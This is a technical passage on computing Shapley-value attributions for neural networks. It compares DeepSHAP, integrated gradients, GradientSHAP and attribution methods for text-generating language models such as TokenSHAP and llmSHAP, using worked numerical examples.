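$$\Delta y^{-}=\tfrac12\bigl[f(-1)-f(0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(1)-f(2)\bigr]=-0.5$$

These values are exact because each part contains only one input. With more inputs, RevealCancel computes a Shapley value for each part and divides it in proportion to the inputs' contributions to the sum. The Rescale rule does the same with all the inputs in a single group. Both rules group inputs before splitting the credit, which generally gives different values from treating each input as a separate player.

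The table compares the rules on this function and three others, always with a baseline of zeros.

| Function and input | Exact Shapley values | Rescale | RevealCancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) at (2, 1, 2) | 1.33, 0.83, −1.17 | 2, 1, −2 | 1.33, 0.67, −1 |
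| ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1) at (2, 1) | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The second function, which Shrikumar and colleagues use to motivate RevealCancel, returns the smaller of its two inputs. Both inputs limit the output, but the Rescale rule assigns a contribution to only one.

In the last row, RevealCancel is exact for each of the two units but still gives the wrong attributions for the network. The inner unit rises from 0 to 1, but the outer unit outputs 0 at both values, so its multiplier is 0 and the inputs get zero attribution. If x₁ were present alone, the inner unit would be 2 and the output would be 1. DeepSHAP misses this because it runs the network only on the complete input and the complete baseline, never on a mixture of the two. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) makes the general point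 that the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. Each additional nonlinear layer can introduce more of this error.

A single unit, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), computes the same function as the two units in the last row. RevealCancel gives it the exact Shapley values, 0.5 and −0.5. So two networks that agree on every input can get different attributions, which cannot happen with Shapley values computed exactly for the same baseline.

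### Operations with several inputs

Max pooling, which many convolutional networks use to shrink an image, replaces a small window of activations with the largest one. DeepLIFT's 2017 paper left open how to pass credit through this step. Lundberg and Lee showed how to compute the Shapley values of a maximum over M inputs in only about M² steps. With a baseline of zero, activations of 5, 4 and 0 get values of 3, 2 and 0, the same split as the three men's prize in their experiment. A gradient would credit only the largest activation. The rule is exact for the pooling step, but the chain rule can still introduce errors elsewhere.

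Shrikumar and colleagues avoid the problem at a classifier's final softmax by explaining the logits instead. Because softmax compares classes, they also subtract the average contribution to all classes. By linearity, the resulting contributions explain how far one class's logit exceeds the average logit, rather than the class's probability.

This workaround fails for softmax inside an attention layer, because its outputs feed into further computation. Attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so neither can be treated as a fixed weight. For example, suppose the two factors are 3 and 2, and both have a baseline of 0. A linear rule that holds one factor at its current value while crediting the other gives each factor 6, for a total of 12, although the product is only 6. The exact rule multiplies each factor's change from baseline by the average of the other factor's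 current and baseline values, which gives each factor 3.

Even with the exact rule for every product, the chain gives the wrong shares. Without the softmax, attention multiplies a query by a key, then multiplies the result by a value vector. If all three are numbers equal to 1, with a baseline of 0, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The chain first splits the credit equally between the value and the query–key product, then splits the product's half between the query and the key. The value therefore gets 1/2, and the query and key get 1/4 each. These are the Owen values when the query and key form a group, which is determined by the network's structure.

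Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so every output depends on every input. Both (1, −1) and (3, −3) become (1, −1), so moving from the first to the second leaves the output unchanged, and the exact Shapley values are zero. But a rule that treats the standard deviation as fixed at 3 gives each input a contribution of 1/3 to the first output.

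The documentation for SHAP's DeepExplainer names TensorFlow and PyTorch as its frameworks but does not list supported operations or explain how the software handles softmax, layer normalisation or attention. By default, DeepExplainer checks that the values add up to the change in output. This check would catch the errors in the fixed-factor product and in layer normalisation, but every row of the table above would pass, as would the shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. For a transformer, it makes sense to compare DeepExplainer with a sampling method on a few inputs before relying on it.

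### Chains of separate models

The output of one model is often an input to another. For example, a bank's risk model may use a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extends DeepSHAP to such cases. The bank explains its own model and sends each company the attribution for that company's score. The company divides this attribution by the change in its score from the background, then multiplies the result by its own model's attributions. None of the three has to share its model, but all must use the same background examples.

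Each model needs only an attribution method whose values add up correctly, so trees and neural networks can be mixed. The result is exact if every model is linear. On a convolutional network that fed a tree-based classifier of handwritten zeros, DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than sampling methods that each used 100,000 samples. Removing DeepSHAP's top-ranked pixels changed the predictions more than removing KernelSHAP's top-ranked pixels, and about as much as removing those ranked highest by a method that samples feature orders.

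That test measures changes in prediction, so it does not show that DeepSHAP was closer to the Shapley values than KernelSHAP. The paper suggests that the package's default regularisation may have affected KernelSHAP. It recommends DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding leads. For high-stakes decisions, it prefers exact methods or simpler models where feasible.

### DASP and ShapNets

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), the method that Ancona and colleagues propose, keeps track of partial inputs without running the network on each one. For player i, it considers random coalitions of every size k drawn from the other M players. A unit in the first layer adds up weighted inputs, so its total over these coalitions has roughly a normal distribution:

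$$Z\sim\mathcal N\Bigl(k\mu,\;k\sigma^2\,\frac{M-k}{M-1}\Bigr)$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the weighted inputs. DASP passes them through each layer to estimate the average output with and without player i. The difference is i's expected contribution at that size, and averaging over all sizes gives its approximate Shapley value.

With n inputs, this takes on the order of n² network evaluations, or about 615,000 for the 784 pixels of a small digit image. Testing only a few coalition sizes reduces this number. DASP still introduces errors because it treats the units within a layer as independent even though they share inputs. It also needs a formula for the mean and variance at each kind of layer, and the paper gives these only for linear layers, ReLU and max pooling.

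The same paper measures DeepLIFT's error most directly. With a fixed zero baseline, DeepSHAP is equivalent to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, so the results apply to both. The first test used a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. For 100 inputs, the researchers computed exact Shapley values from all 262,144 coalitions. The other two tests used 50 DNA sequences and 50 handwritten digits, with reference values estimated from long sampling runs. DASP had lower error than DeepLIFT in all three tests, but the results appear only as charts, so the size of the gap is hard to state. The networks were small, and none contained attention.

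On the DNA task, the most accurate of the fast backward methods used the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the final dense layer. Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended the same combination, though their reason was that RevealCancel assigned importance to noise in the convolutional layers. A rule that is more accurate for one unit is therefore not necessarily better throughout a network.

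Chen and colleagues' 2019 paper also measured error exactly, on a single ReLU with four inputs and a constant of 100. Over 100 random inputs, a modified RevealCancel was much closer to the Shapley values than the Rescale rule and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. This result, too, appears only as a chart, and a test on a single unit can't show whether errors build up across layers.

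ShapNets, from *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021), avoid some of the approximation by changing the model. Each unit typically has two to four inputs, so computing its exact Shapley values requires at most 16 coalitions. A single forward pass produces both the prediction and the explanation, so training can also push the explanations towards what people expect. In their survey, Chen and colleagues explain that a ShapNet with one hidden layer gives exact values but predicts less accurately than other networks. Deeper ShapNets predict better, but they combine values layer by layer, so their values are only approximate. Neither version can explain a network already trained with a different design.

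### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

Transformers already compute attention weights between tokens, so using them as an explanation would take little extra computation if they had the properties a good explanation needs. *Attention flow* treats these weights as the capacities of pipes between layers and finds the largest total flow from the input tokens to the output. A token's score is the amount that flows out of it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that these scores are Shapley values if the players are tokens in one layer and v(S) is the total flow that can pass through the tokens in S.

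Their proof assumes that blocking one token never changes the flow through another, because tokens in the same layer have no pipes between them. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. Two tokens each have a pipe of capacity 0.5 into a third, but only one pipe of capacity 0.5 leads out of it. Together they can deliver only 0.5, the same as either alone, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. A maximum-flow algorithm can assign 0.5 to one token and 0 to the other, which violates symmetry.

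Metzger and colleagues repair the claim by calculating each token's maximum flow separately and defining v(S) as the sum of the flows for the tokens in S. In the example, each token then gets 0.5 and the total is 1, twice what the network can carry. They acknowledge that this makes the link to Shapley values trivial. Any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of the game that adds them up. This is true even of raw attention weights, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had concluded that no game could make them Shapley values when tokens get unequal attention.

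Covert and colleagues object that attention flow treats tokens' influences as strictly additive and so leaves out interactions, whereas SHAP removes inputs and measures the prediction. Only SHAP's explanation is additive, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe it as assuming additive contributions too. Its value function can include any interaction, such as the one in "not bad film". Attention flow also does not use the classifier's final layer, so it gives the same scores for every class and cannot give "bad" a negative value.

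Newer work still builds games from attention. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply attention weights by the positive part of their gradients for a chosen class, which at least makes the scores depend on the class. Their first value function adds up the scores of the visible tokens, so each token's Shapley value is its own score. They state that such Shapley values describe the model only as well as the substitute game does.

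## Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which follows a network's output along the straight line from a baseline to the input. DeepSHAP runs the network only on the two endpoints. With a black baseline, integrated gradients amounts to gradually brightening the image from black and recording how strongly each pixel affects the score at each level of brightness. The number of passes through the network does not depend on the number of pixels. The attributions are Aumann–Shapley values, which equal ordinary Shapley values only for some functions.

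### From the baseline to the input

A gradient is a list of partial derivatives, one for each input. Each gives the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes slightly, and one backward pass computes them all. Integrated gradients multiplies an input's difference from the baseline by its average partial derivative along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

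The attributions sum to the change in output because of the chain rule. As α rises from 0 to 1, each input moves at a constant speed of xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)$$

Integrating the left side gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. This argument requires a continuous output, so integrated gradients, unlike Shapley values, does not work for a yes-or-no decision. Such a decision is flat everywhere except where it jumps, so every attribution is zero, as Stiller and colleagues point out.

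For the function x₁x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, x₁ and x₂ both equal α along the line from the baseline to (1, 1). The partial derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are therefore α² and 2α². Their averages along the line are 1/3 and 2/3, which sum to the output of 1.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Their formula takes the gradient at the far end of each step. For x₁x₂², 20 steps give a total of 1.076, while using the midpoints instead would give 0.999.

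Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input also get the same attributions. With DeepLIFT, their attributions can differ. Gradient-based attributions can still differ from the Shapley values. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), integrated gradients gives 2 and −1, as does DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

### Players that join in small pieces

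Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value in 1974 to games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. Economists use the extension to divide the cost of a project among people who demand different amounts of what it provides.

Suppose we divide each input of x₁x₂² into k equal pieces and add all 2k pieces in a random order. Each piece of x₁ increases the output by x₂²/k, where x₂ is equally likely to be at any of its k + 1 levels from 0 to 1. Averaging over those levels and summing over the pieces gives x₁ a total of (2k + 1)/(6k).

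| Pieces per input | Total for x₁ | Total for x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| 10 | 7/20 | 13/20 |
| Infinitely many | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The first row contains the ordinary Shapley values and the last contains the integrated gradients. When very many pieces join in random order, almost exactly 30% of each input has joined by the time 30% of all the pieces have. Nearly every random order therefore stays close to the straight line. Stiller and colleagues saw the same convergence in a simulation of the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow. As they increased the number of points in space from 32 to 128, the Shapley values, scaled by the number of points, approached the Aumann–Shapley density.

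This also makes integrated gradients attributions easier to add up. An image region's total Shapley value generally changes when the region is divided into smaller players, but its total under integrated gradients stays the same because all of its pixels fade in together, regardless of how they are grouped. One can therefore add up the attributions of a dog's pixels to find what the dog contributes.

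### The multilinear extension

Shapley values are also integrals along a diagonal, but of a different function. Guillermo Owen, who later proposed the Owen value, introduced this function in 1972 as the *multilinear extension* of a game. Suppose each player i is present with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The expected value of the resulting coalition is

$$F(p_1,\dots,p_n)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-p_i)$$

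The partial derivative of F with respect to pᵢ is player i's expected marginal contribution to a random coalition of the others. Setting every probability to p and integrating gives the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(p,\dots,p)\,dp$$

To see why, consider the probability that a particular coalition S of the other players forms, which is p^|S|(1 − p)^(n−|S|−1). Integrating this over p from 0 to 1 gives |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the weight in the Shapley formula.

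For "not bad film", let a be the probability that "not" is present and b the probability that "bad" is. The extension is −a − 4b + 7ab. On the diagonal, where a = b = p, its derivatives with respect to a and b are −1 + 7p and −4 + 7p. Their averages over p from 0 to 1 are 2.5 and −0.5, which are the Shapley values of "not" and "bad".

For a photograph with a black baseline, the multilinear extension halfway along the diagonal, at p = 1/2, is an average score over many images in which each patch is either fully visible or black. Integrated gradients instead uses a single image at half brightness, whose score generally differs from that average.

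### Where the two methods agree

Suppose the output is a sum of terms, each a constant times a product of distinct inputs measured from the baseline, such as 3(x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ − x′₂). A term with t inputs becomes zero if any of them is set to its baseline value, so each input's Shapley value from that term is 1/t of the term.

Along the straight line, the term equals αᵗ times its full value. Multiplying any one input's partial derivative by its difference from the baseline gives αᵗ⁻¹ times the full value, and integrating this also gives 1/t of the full value. Both methods are linear, so they agree on the whole sum. They also agree on products of raw inputs, such as x₁x₂, because writing each input as its baseline plus a difference and multiplying out gives a sum of such terms. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves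 the result for these products by a different route, and adds that the methods agree on sums of differentiable functions of one input each.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree when one input in a product is squared. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each because neither input raises the output above zero alone. One way to explain the difference is to start with the product abc, where both methods give each input 1/3. If b and c always move together, they can be treated as one input x₂, and the product becomes x₁x₂², with a as x₁. Integrated gradients gives x₂ the sum of the shares for b and c, while the Shapley formula now has only two players and gives each 1/2.

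Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that integrated gradients always divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ gets 100/101 of the credit, and they consider an equal split naive. Their objection is reasonable if x₁ can take values between 0 and 1. If x₁ is always 0 or 1, x₁¹⁰⁰ equals x₁, and the exponent only affects the model's output on inputs that never occur. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) applies the same rule to Taylor expansions, which approximate a function by a sum of such products.

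The methods also agree on some functions with squares. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) rescale every input to run from 0 at the baseline to 1, then prove that the methods agree on any product in which each input passes through the same function. For example, both methods attribute 1/2 to each input of x₁²x₂². They note that such interactions are still quite special.

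Networks often contain functions outside these classes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives 1 to the first input and 0 to the second, because the first is smaller all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output is zero if either input is absent. The researchers call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), integrated gradients is undefined because the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line.

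### GradientSHAP

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, propose *expected gradients*, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. SHAP implements it as GradientExplainer, and Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, calls it GradientSHAP. Computing a full integral for every background example would be slow, so the algorithm samples both the example and the point on the line:

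1. Draw a background example x′ at random.
2. Draw α uniformly between 0 and 1, and form the point x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Compute the gradient at that point and multiply it by x − x′, input by input.
4. Repeat, and average the results.

The average converges to the mean of the integrated gradients over the background examples. These attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on the background data, as SHAP's documentation states. The marginal Shapley values have the same total, but they are averages of baseline Shapley values, so the individual attributions generally differ no matter how many samples are used. For example, suppose the model is x₁x₂², and half of the background examples are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). At the input (1, 1), GradientSHAP converges to 1/6 and 1/3, while the marginal Shapley values are 1/4 and 1/4.

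For GradientSHAP's result to approximate SHAP values, the network has to be close to a function on which integrated gradients and Shapley values agree. Captum's *attribution algorithms* page instead says the approximation holds if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear. Independence makes the marginal and conditional functions equal, but it does not make integrated gradients equal to Shapley values. The linearity condition adds nothing, because every Shapley explanation is already a linear function of which parts are present.

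The random draws also make the total uncertain, which does not happen in permutation sampling. For x₁x₂² with a baseline of zeros, the correct total is 1, but a single draw gives 3α², which ranges from 0 to 3. Averaging over draws reduces the standard error to about 0.06 with SHAP's default of 200 draws and 0.40 with Captum's default of 5. Captum's default is too low for most purposes.

SHAP can report this uncertainty as variances. Captum can return a "convergence delta" for each draw, which is the gap between the sum of that draw's attributions and the difference in output. For x₁x₂², these two quantities can differ by as much as 2 in a single draw even when the method is working correctly, although Captum's documentation describes them as very close, so the useful check is the average of the deltas.

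Both libraries can add random noise to the input before each draw. They leave this off by default, although Captum's description lists it as a regular step. With noise, the attributions explain the average output on noisy copies of the input. Noise can also generate the baselines, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes Gaussian noise around the input as a common source of them. If the noise is small, these baselines score almost the same as the input, so the attributions sum to nearly zero and do little to explain why the input's score is high.

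Users can also explain an intermediate layer, as in SHAP's demonstration *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)*. The players are then the layer's activations instead of the pixels. A straight line between two sets of activations generally doesn't match any sequence of faded images, so explaining a layer changes what the heatmap measures as well as its resolution.

Because each draw needs only one gradient, Erion and colleagues could also use expected gradients during training. They penalised networks for giving neighbouring pixels very different attributions, using a single draw per training step. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the penalty more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%.

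### What lies between the baseline and the input

Every attribution contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black baseline gives black pixels no credit, just as a black fill does for Shapley values. Averaging over baseline photographs reduces this problem, because few of them are black in the same places as the input. The same factor copies the input's outlines onto the heatmap, which can make it look convincing even when the gradients are uninformative. Randomisation checks can help reveal this.

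Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone is not enough because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly so that its "elephant" score is zero. With that photograph as the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. They suggest a black image or pure noise, and prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly.

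Several baselines can also have a score of zero but give different attributions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* with a polynomial in one variable that is zero at 1, 2 and 3. Their example does not work, because a single input gets the whole change in output whichever zero is used as the baseline. The problem appears with two inputs. For the function x₁ + x₂ − 1 at (1, 1), the baseline (1, 0) gives all the credit to x₂, and the baseline (0, 1) gives it all to x₁.

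The images along the line from the baseline to the input can be unrealistic, like the mixed inputs in Shapley calculations. Integrated gradients with a black baseline uses darkened photographs, which are probably less strange than photographs covered in black squares. GradientSHAP blends two photographs, for example by superimposing a kitchen on a beach, whereas the marginal function would put half of one beside half of the other.

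A small part of the line from the baseline to the image can determine most of the heatmap. If a classifier's score rises from 0 to 0.9 while the image brightens from 2% to 10%, most of the total attribution comes from gradients on nearly black images. Those gradients may have little to do with how the classifier processes the photograph at full brightness.

Gradual fading is harder to interpret for text than for images. Integrated gradients moves each token's embedding gradually from a baseline to its actual value, then sums the attributions of the embedding's components to get the token's attribution. Halfway along, the embedding usually matches no token, and there is no reason to think that half of the embedding for "not" means a weaker "not". Training on real text does little to determine how the network responds to such inputs. Computing Shapley values by replacing hidden words with a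 mask token avoids these in-between embeddings, although the masked sentences may also be unlike the network's training data.

Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of zeros as the baseline for text. They acknowledge that it is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, this baseline helped them find that the name "charles" triggered a yes-or-no label. So the method can reveal a suspicious pattern even if scaling the embeddings between zero and their actual values has no clear meaning.

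A baseline of zeros works badly if the network first applies layer normalisation to each embedding. Shrinking an embedding hardly changes its normalised form, so nearly all of the change in output occurs very close to zero. Evenly spaced steps may miss this change, and the attributions would then have the wrong sum, which is a good reason to check the sum.

### The dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the natural choice. They defined *path methods*, which integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. They cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing and stated that only path methods satisfy linearity, have the correct sum, give zero to ignored inputs and depend only on the function. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs equally.

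Both steps had gaps. Baseline Shapley values satisfy the first step's four conditions but average over n! paths instead of following one, as noted in the 2017 paper. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn published counterexamples to this step in 2022 and traced the problem to differences between cost sharing and machine learning. For example, costs normally rise with demand, while a network's output can rise or fall as an input grows.

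In 2021, Lerma and Lucas found a problem with the second step. The symmetry condition applies only when two interchangeable inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and still follow a curved path in all others.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired both steps by adding two axioms. The first requires that if a function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input, none of its attributions are negative. The methods that satisfy this axiom and the earlier conditions are exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never turn back. The second axiom requires that attributions stay the same when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. One can then rescale any baseline to zeros and any input to ones if they differ in every feature. The symmetry condition covers this case,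 so the path must be straight.

The repaired theorem proves that integrated gradients is unique only among methods that follow a single path. Baseline Shapley values satisfy all the other axioms, so uniqueness in this theorem depends on the restriction to one path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness without this restriction, using an axiom called *proportionality*. It requires attributions to be proportional to the inputs' values when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero.

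For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives 16 and 48, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining a model, and they doubt that any single method is best. The mathematics is now sound, but it gives no general reason to prefer either set of attributions.

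### Cost and measured agreement

Gradients save the most computation when there are many players. According to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, each input requires one pass per step for integrated gradients, one pass per sample for GradientSHAP, and one pass per feature for each sample for Shapley value sampling. With the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image as players, a single random order takes about 50,000 model calls, while integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

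The advantage is smaller for patches. Computing a gradient requires a forward and a backward pass, which together take roughly as long as three ordinary model calls. SHAP's default of 200 gradients therefore takes about as long as evaluating three random orders of 196 patches. Three orders would give very noisy estimates of the Shapley values, but sampling more orders would reduce the error, whereas GradientSHAP would still converge to a different quantity with more samples.

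Direct comparisons with Shapley values mostly involve small models. Feng and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 artificial data points from each of two functions, one additive with five inputs and one with interactions among eight. They compared integrated gradients with baseline Shapley values at 100 points. The two methods agree exactly on the additive function, and the fitted network introduced only modest differences. On the second function, the methods did not differ much more for the network than for the function itself. Feng and colleagues present these results as histograms, without summarizing the error. They recommend baseline Shapley values for tabular data because that method also works with decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

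Liu and colleagues' method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, starts from random coalitions instead of one fixed baseline and averages the results. They compared its rankings with exact Shapley values in a simple maze game with 12 or 20 players, using a small network that predicted the reward. Its rankings agreed with the Shapley values better than those from integrated gradients with a zero, average or random baseline. On 500 ImageNet photographs, however, removing its top-ranked pixels had about the same effect as removing those chosen by integrated gradients with a zero or average baseline.

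The method itself does not converge to Shapley values, because it starts from each coalition and fades in all the missing players together. The published algorithm also samples coalition sizes unevenly. With 12 players, about 89% of its baselines would have no players or all but one.

Hama and colleagues tested a related idea on real data. Their value function averages the outputs of recorded data points that resemble the input in its visible features. They introduce each feature's similarity requirement gradually so that they can compute gradients. On particle-collision data with 16 features, their method did almost as well as exact Shapley values on insertion and deletion tests. On data with 1,024 chemical features, it did much better than Shapley values estimated by sampling.

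They explain the good results by proving that, with many features, their gradual value function is close to multilinear over most of its domain. But the exceptions include the start of the diagonal, where almost all of the change in value occurs. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem, although they compare test scores rather than the attributions themselves.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 scores, using artificial data with correlated features. Each score measured how the output changed when they kept or removed the top-ranked features. Expected gradients scored better on 17, but usually by a small margin, such as 3.73 against 3.67. The significance test (p = 0.00007) overstates the evidence because it treats the 18 scores as independent, although they all come from the same data. Plain gradients did about as badly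 as a random ranking on most of the scores.

Large networks may behave differently. In Covert and colleagues' deletion test on ImageNette, integrated gradients ranked a vision transformer's patches barely better than chance, while converged KernelSHAP did far better. The two methods used different removal rules, so the test does not isolate the effect of replacing Shapley's many paths with a single straight line.

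## Language models that generate text

A classifier returns a score that Shapley values can divide among the words of the input. A language model that writes a summary or answers a question returns text, so the analyst must first convert that text to a number. The value function v depends on the conversion method as much as on the removal rule.

### Three ways to score an answer

One option is the log-probability of the original answer. The model writes an answer y to the full prompt x. For each coalition S, the software then shows the model the partial prompt, forces it to repeat the original answer, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

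$$v(S)=\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x_S)$$

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores answers by forcing the original tokens. When decoding is random, it explains the most frequent answer in 500 attempts.

Another option is the probability of a single token in the answer, such as a name or number. One can also have the model answer each partial prompt and measure how similar each new answer is to the original.

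Suppose the prompt is "Politely name France's capital" and the answer is "Certainly! The capital is Paris." The players are "Politely" and "France's", and the other words always stay visible. In the table, the score for shared words is the cosine similarity of the two answers' word counts. The probabilities and similarities in meaning are hypothetical.

| Visible players | New answer | Log-probability of original answer | Probability of "Paris" | Shared words | Similarity in meaning |
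| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | London. | −12 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Politely | Certainly! The capital is London. | −4 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| France's | Paris. | −9 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| both | Certainly! The capital is Paris. | −1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| **Value of "Politely"** | | **8** | **0** | **0.68** | **0.2** |
| **Value of "France's"** | | **3** | **0.90** | **0.32** | **0.4** |

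"Politely" ranks first by log-probability because it makes the polite opening much more likely, but it receives no attribution if we explain only the token "Paris". The two similarity measures also give different results, because four of the answer's five words are unrelated to France.

Keeping the original answer fixed while removing parts of the prompt can hide what the prompt contributed. If the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the model already has "France" in its context when it predicts "Paris". Removing the country from the prompt would hardly change the probability of "Paris", so a heatmap for that token could suggest that the model didn't use the country in the prompt.

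Similarity scores can miss changes in probability. If removing a word lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.6, a model that always picks the most likely token still outputs "Paris", so the score does not change.

In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared log-probability with several similarity measures on summaries and question answering. Log-probability produced clearly different rankings of the parts of the input than the other measures did. The researchers then removed the top-ranked parts and tracked the change in three scores. Rankings based on log-probability did well on all three, so the researchers recommend using log-probability where it is available. The closest substitute was BERTScore, which compares two texts using their token embeddings.

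In their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, more people thought the BERTScore heatmaps explained the summaries better. The participants could judge only whether a heatmap looked plausible, because they couldn't see which words the model had used.

### TokenSHAP

In *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), the model writes a new answer for every sampled coalition, and v(S) is the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of that answer and the original. TF-IDF counts the words in each text and gives more weight to rarer ones. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any model.

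TokenSHAP's estimate for a word is the average similarity over sampled coalitions that contain the word, minus the average over those that lack it. This leaves out the Shapley weights. If the sample included every coalition, the result would be the Banzhaf value, a different index from game theory that weights all coalitions equally. In the three-patch game, each patch would get 1/2 instead of 1/3, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1.

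TokenSHAP's final rescaling does not turn its values into Shapley values. Suppose one word adds 1 to the score by itself, and four other words together add 1 only when all four are present. The Shapley values are 1 for the lone word and 1/4 for each of the others. Weighting all subsets of words equally gives the others 1/8 each, so the lone word gets eight times as much credit as each of them instead of four times.

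The sample always includes the coalitions that hide exactly one word. If it contains no others, the ranking is the same as from removing one word at a time, which fails for overlapping words as it did for "1 OR 1". (The printed pseudocode never samples beyond these coalitions, probably because of a misprint, since the experiments use larger samples.)

To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these got less credit than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when the model Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 when the ratings were random. Random ratings should produce no gap on average, so chance or the design of the test may account for much of TokenSHAP's result.

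### When v itself is random

Language models usually draw each token at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same coalition can therefore score 0.8 on one call and 0.6 on the next. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) works out which Shapley axioms hold in four versions of the calculation.

| Version | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls for 10 features |
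| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All coalitions, new answer each time | fails | holds | holds | 10,240 |
| All coalitions, stored answers | holds | holds | holds | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of 3 features | fails | fails | holds | 64 |
| Removing one feature at a time | fails | holds | holds | 11 |

Efficiency requires the scores of partial inputs to cancel when the words' Shapley values are summed. For "not bad film", the score of "not" alone is added in the value of "not" and subtracted in the value of "bad". If that score is sampled separately each time, the two results generally differ and don't cancel. Storing the first score for each coalition and reusing it restores the cancellation.

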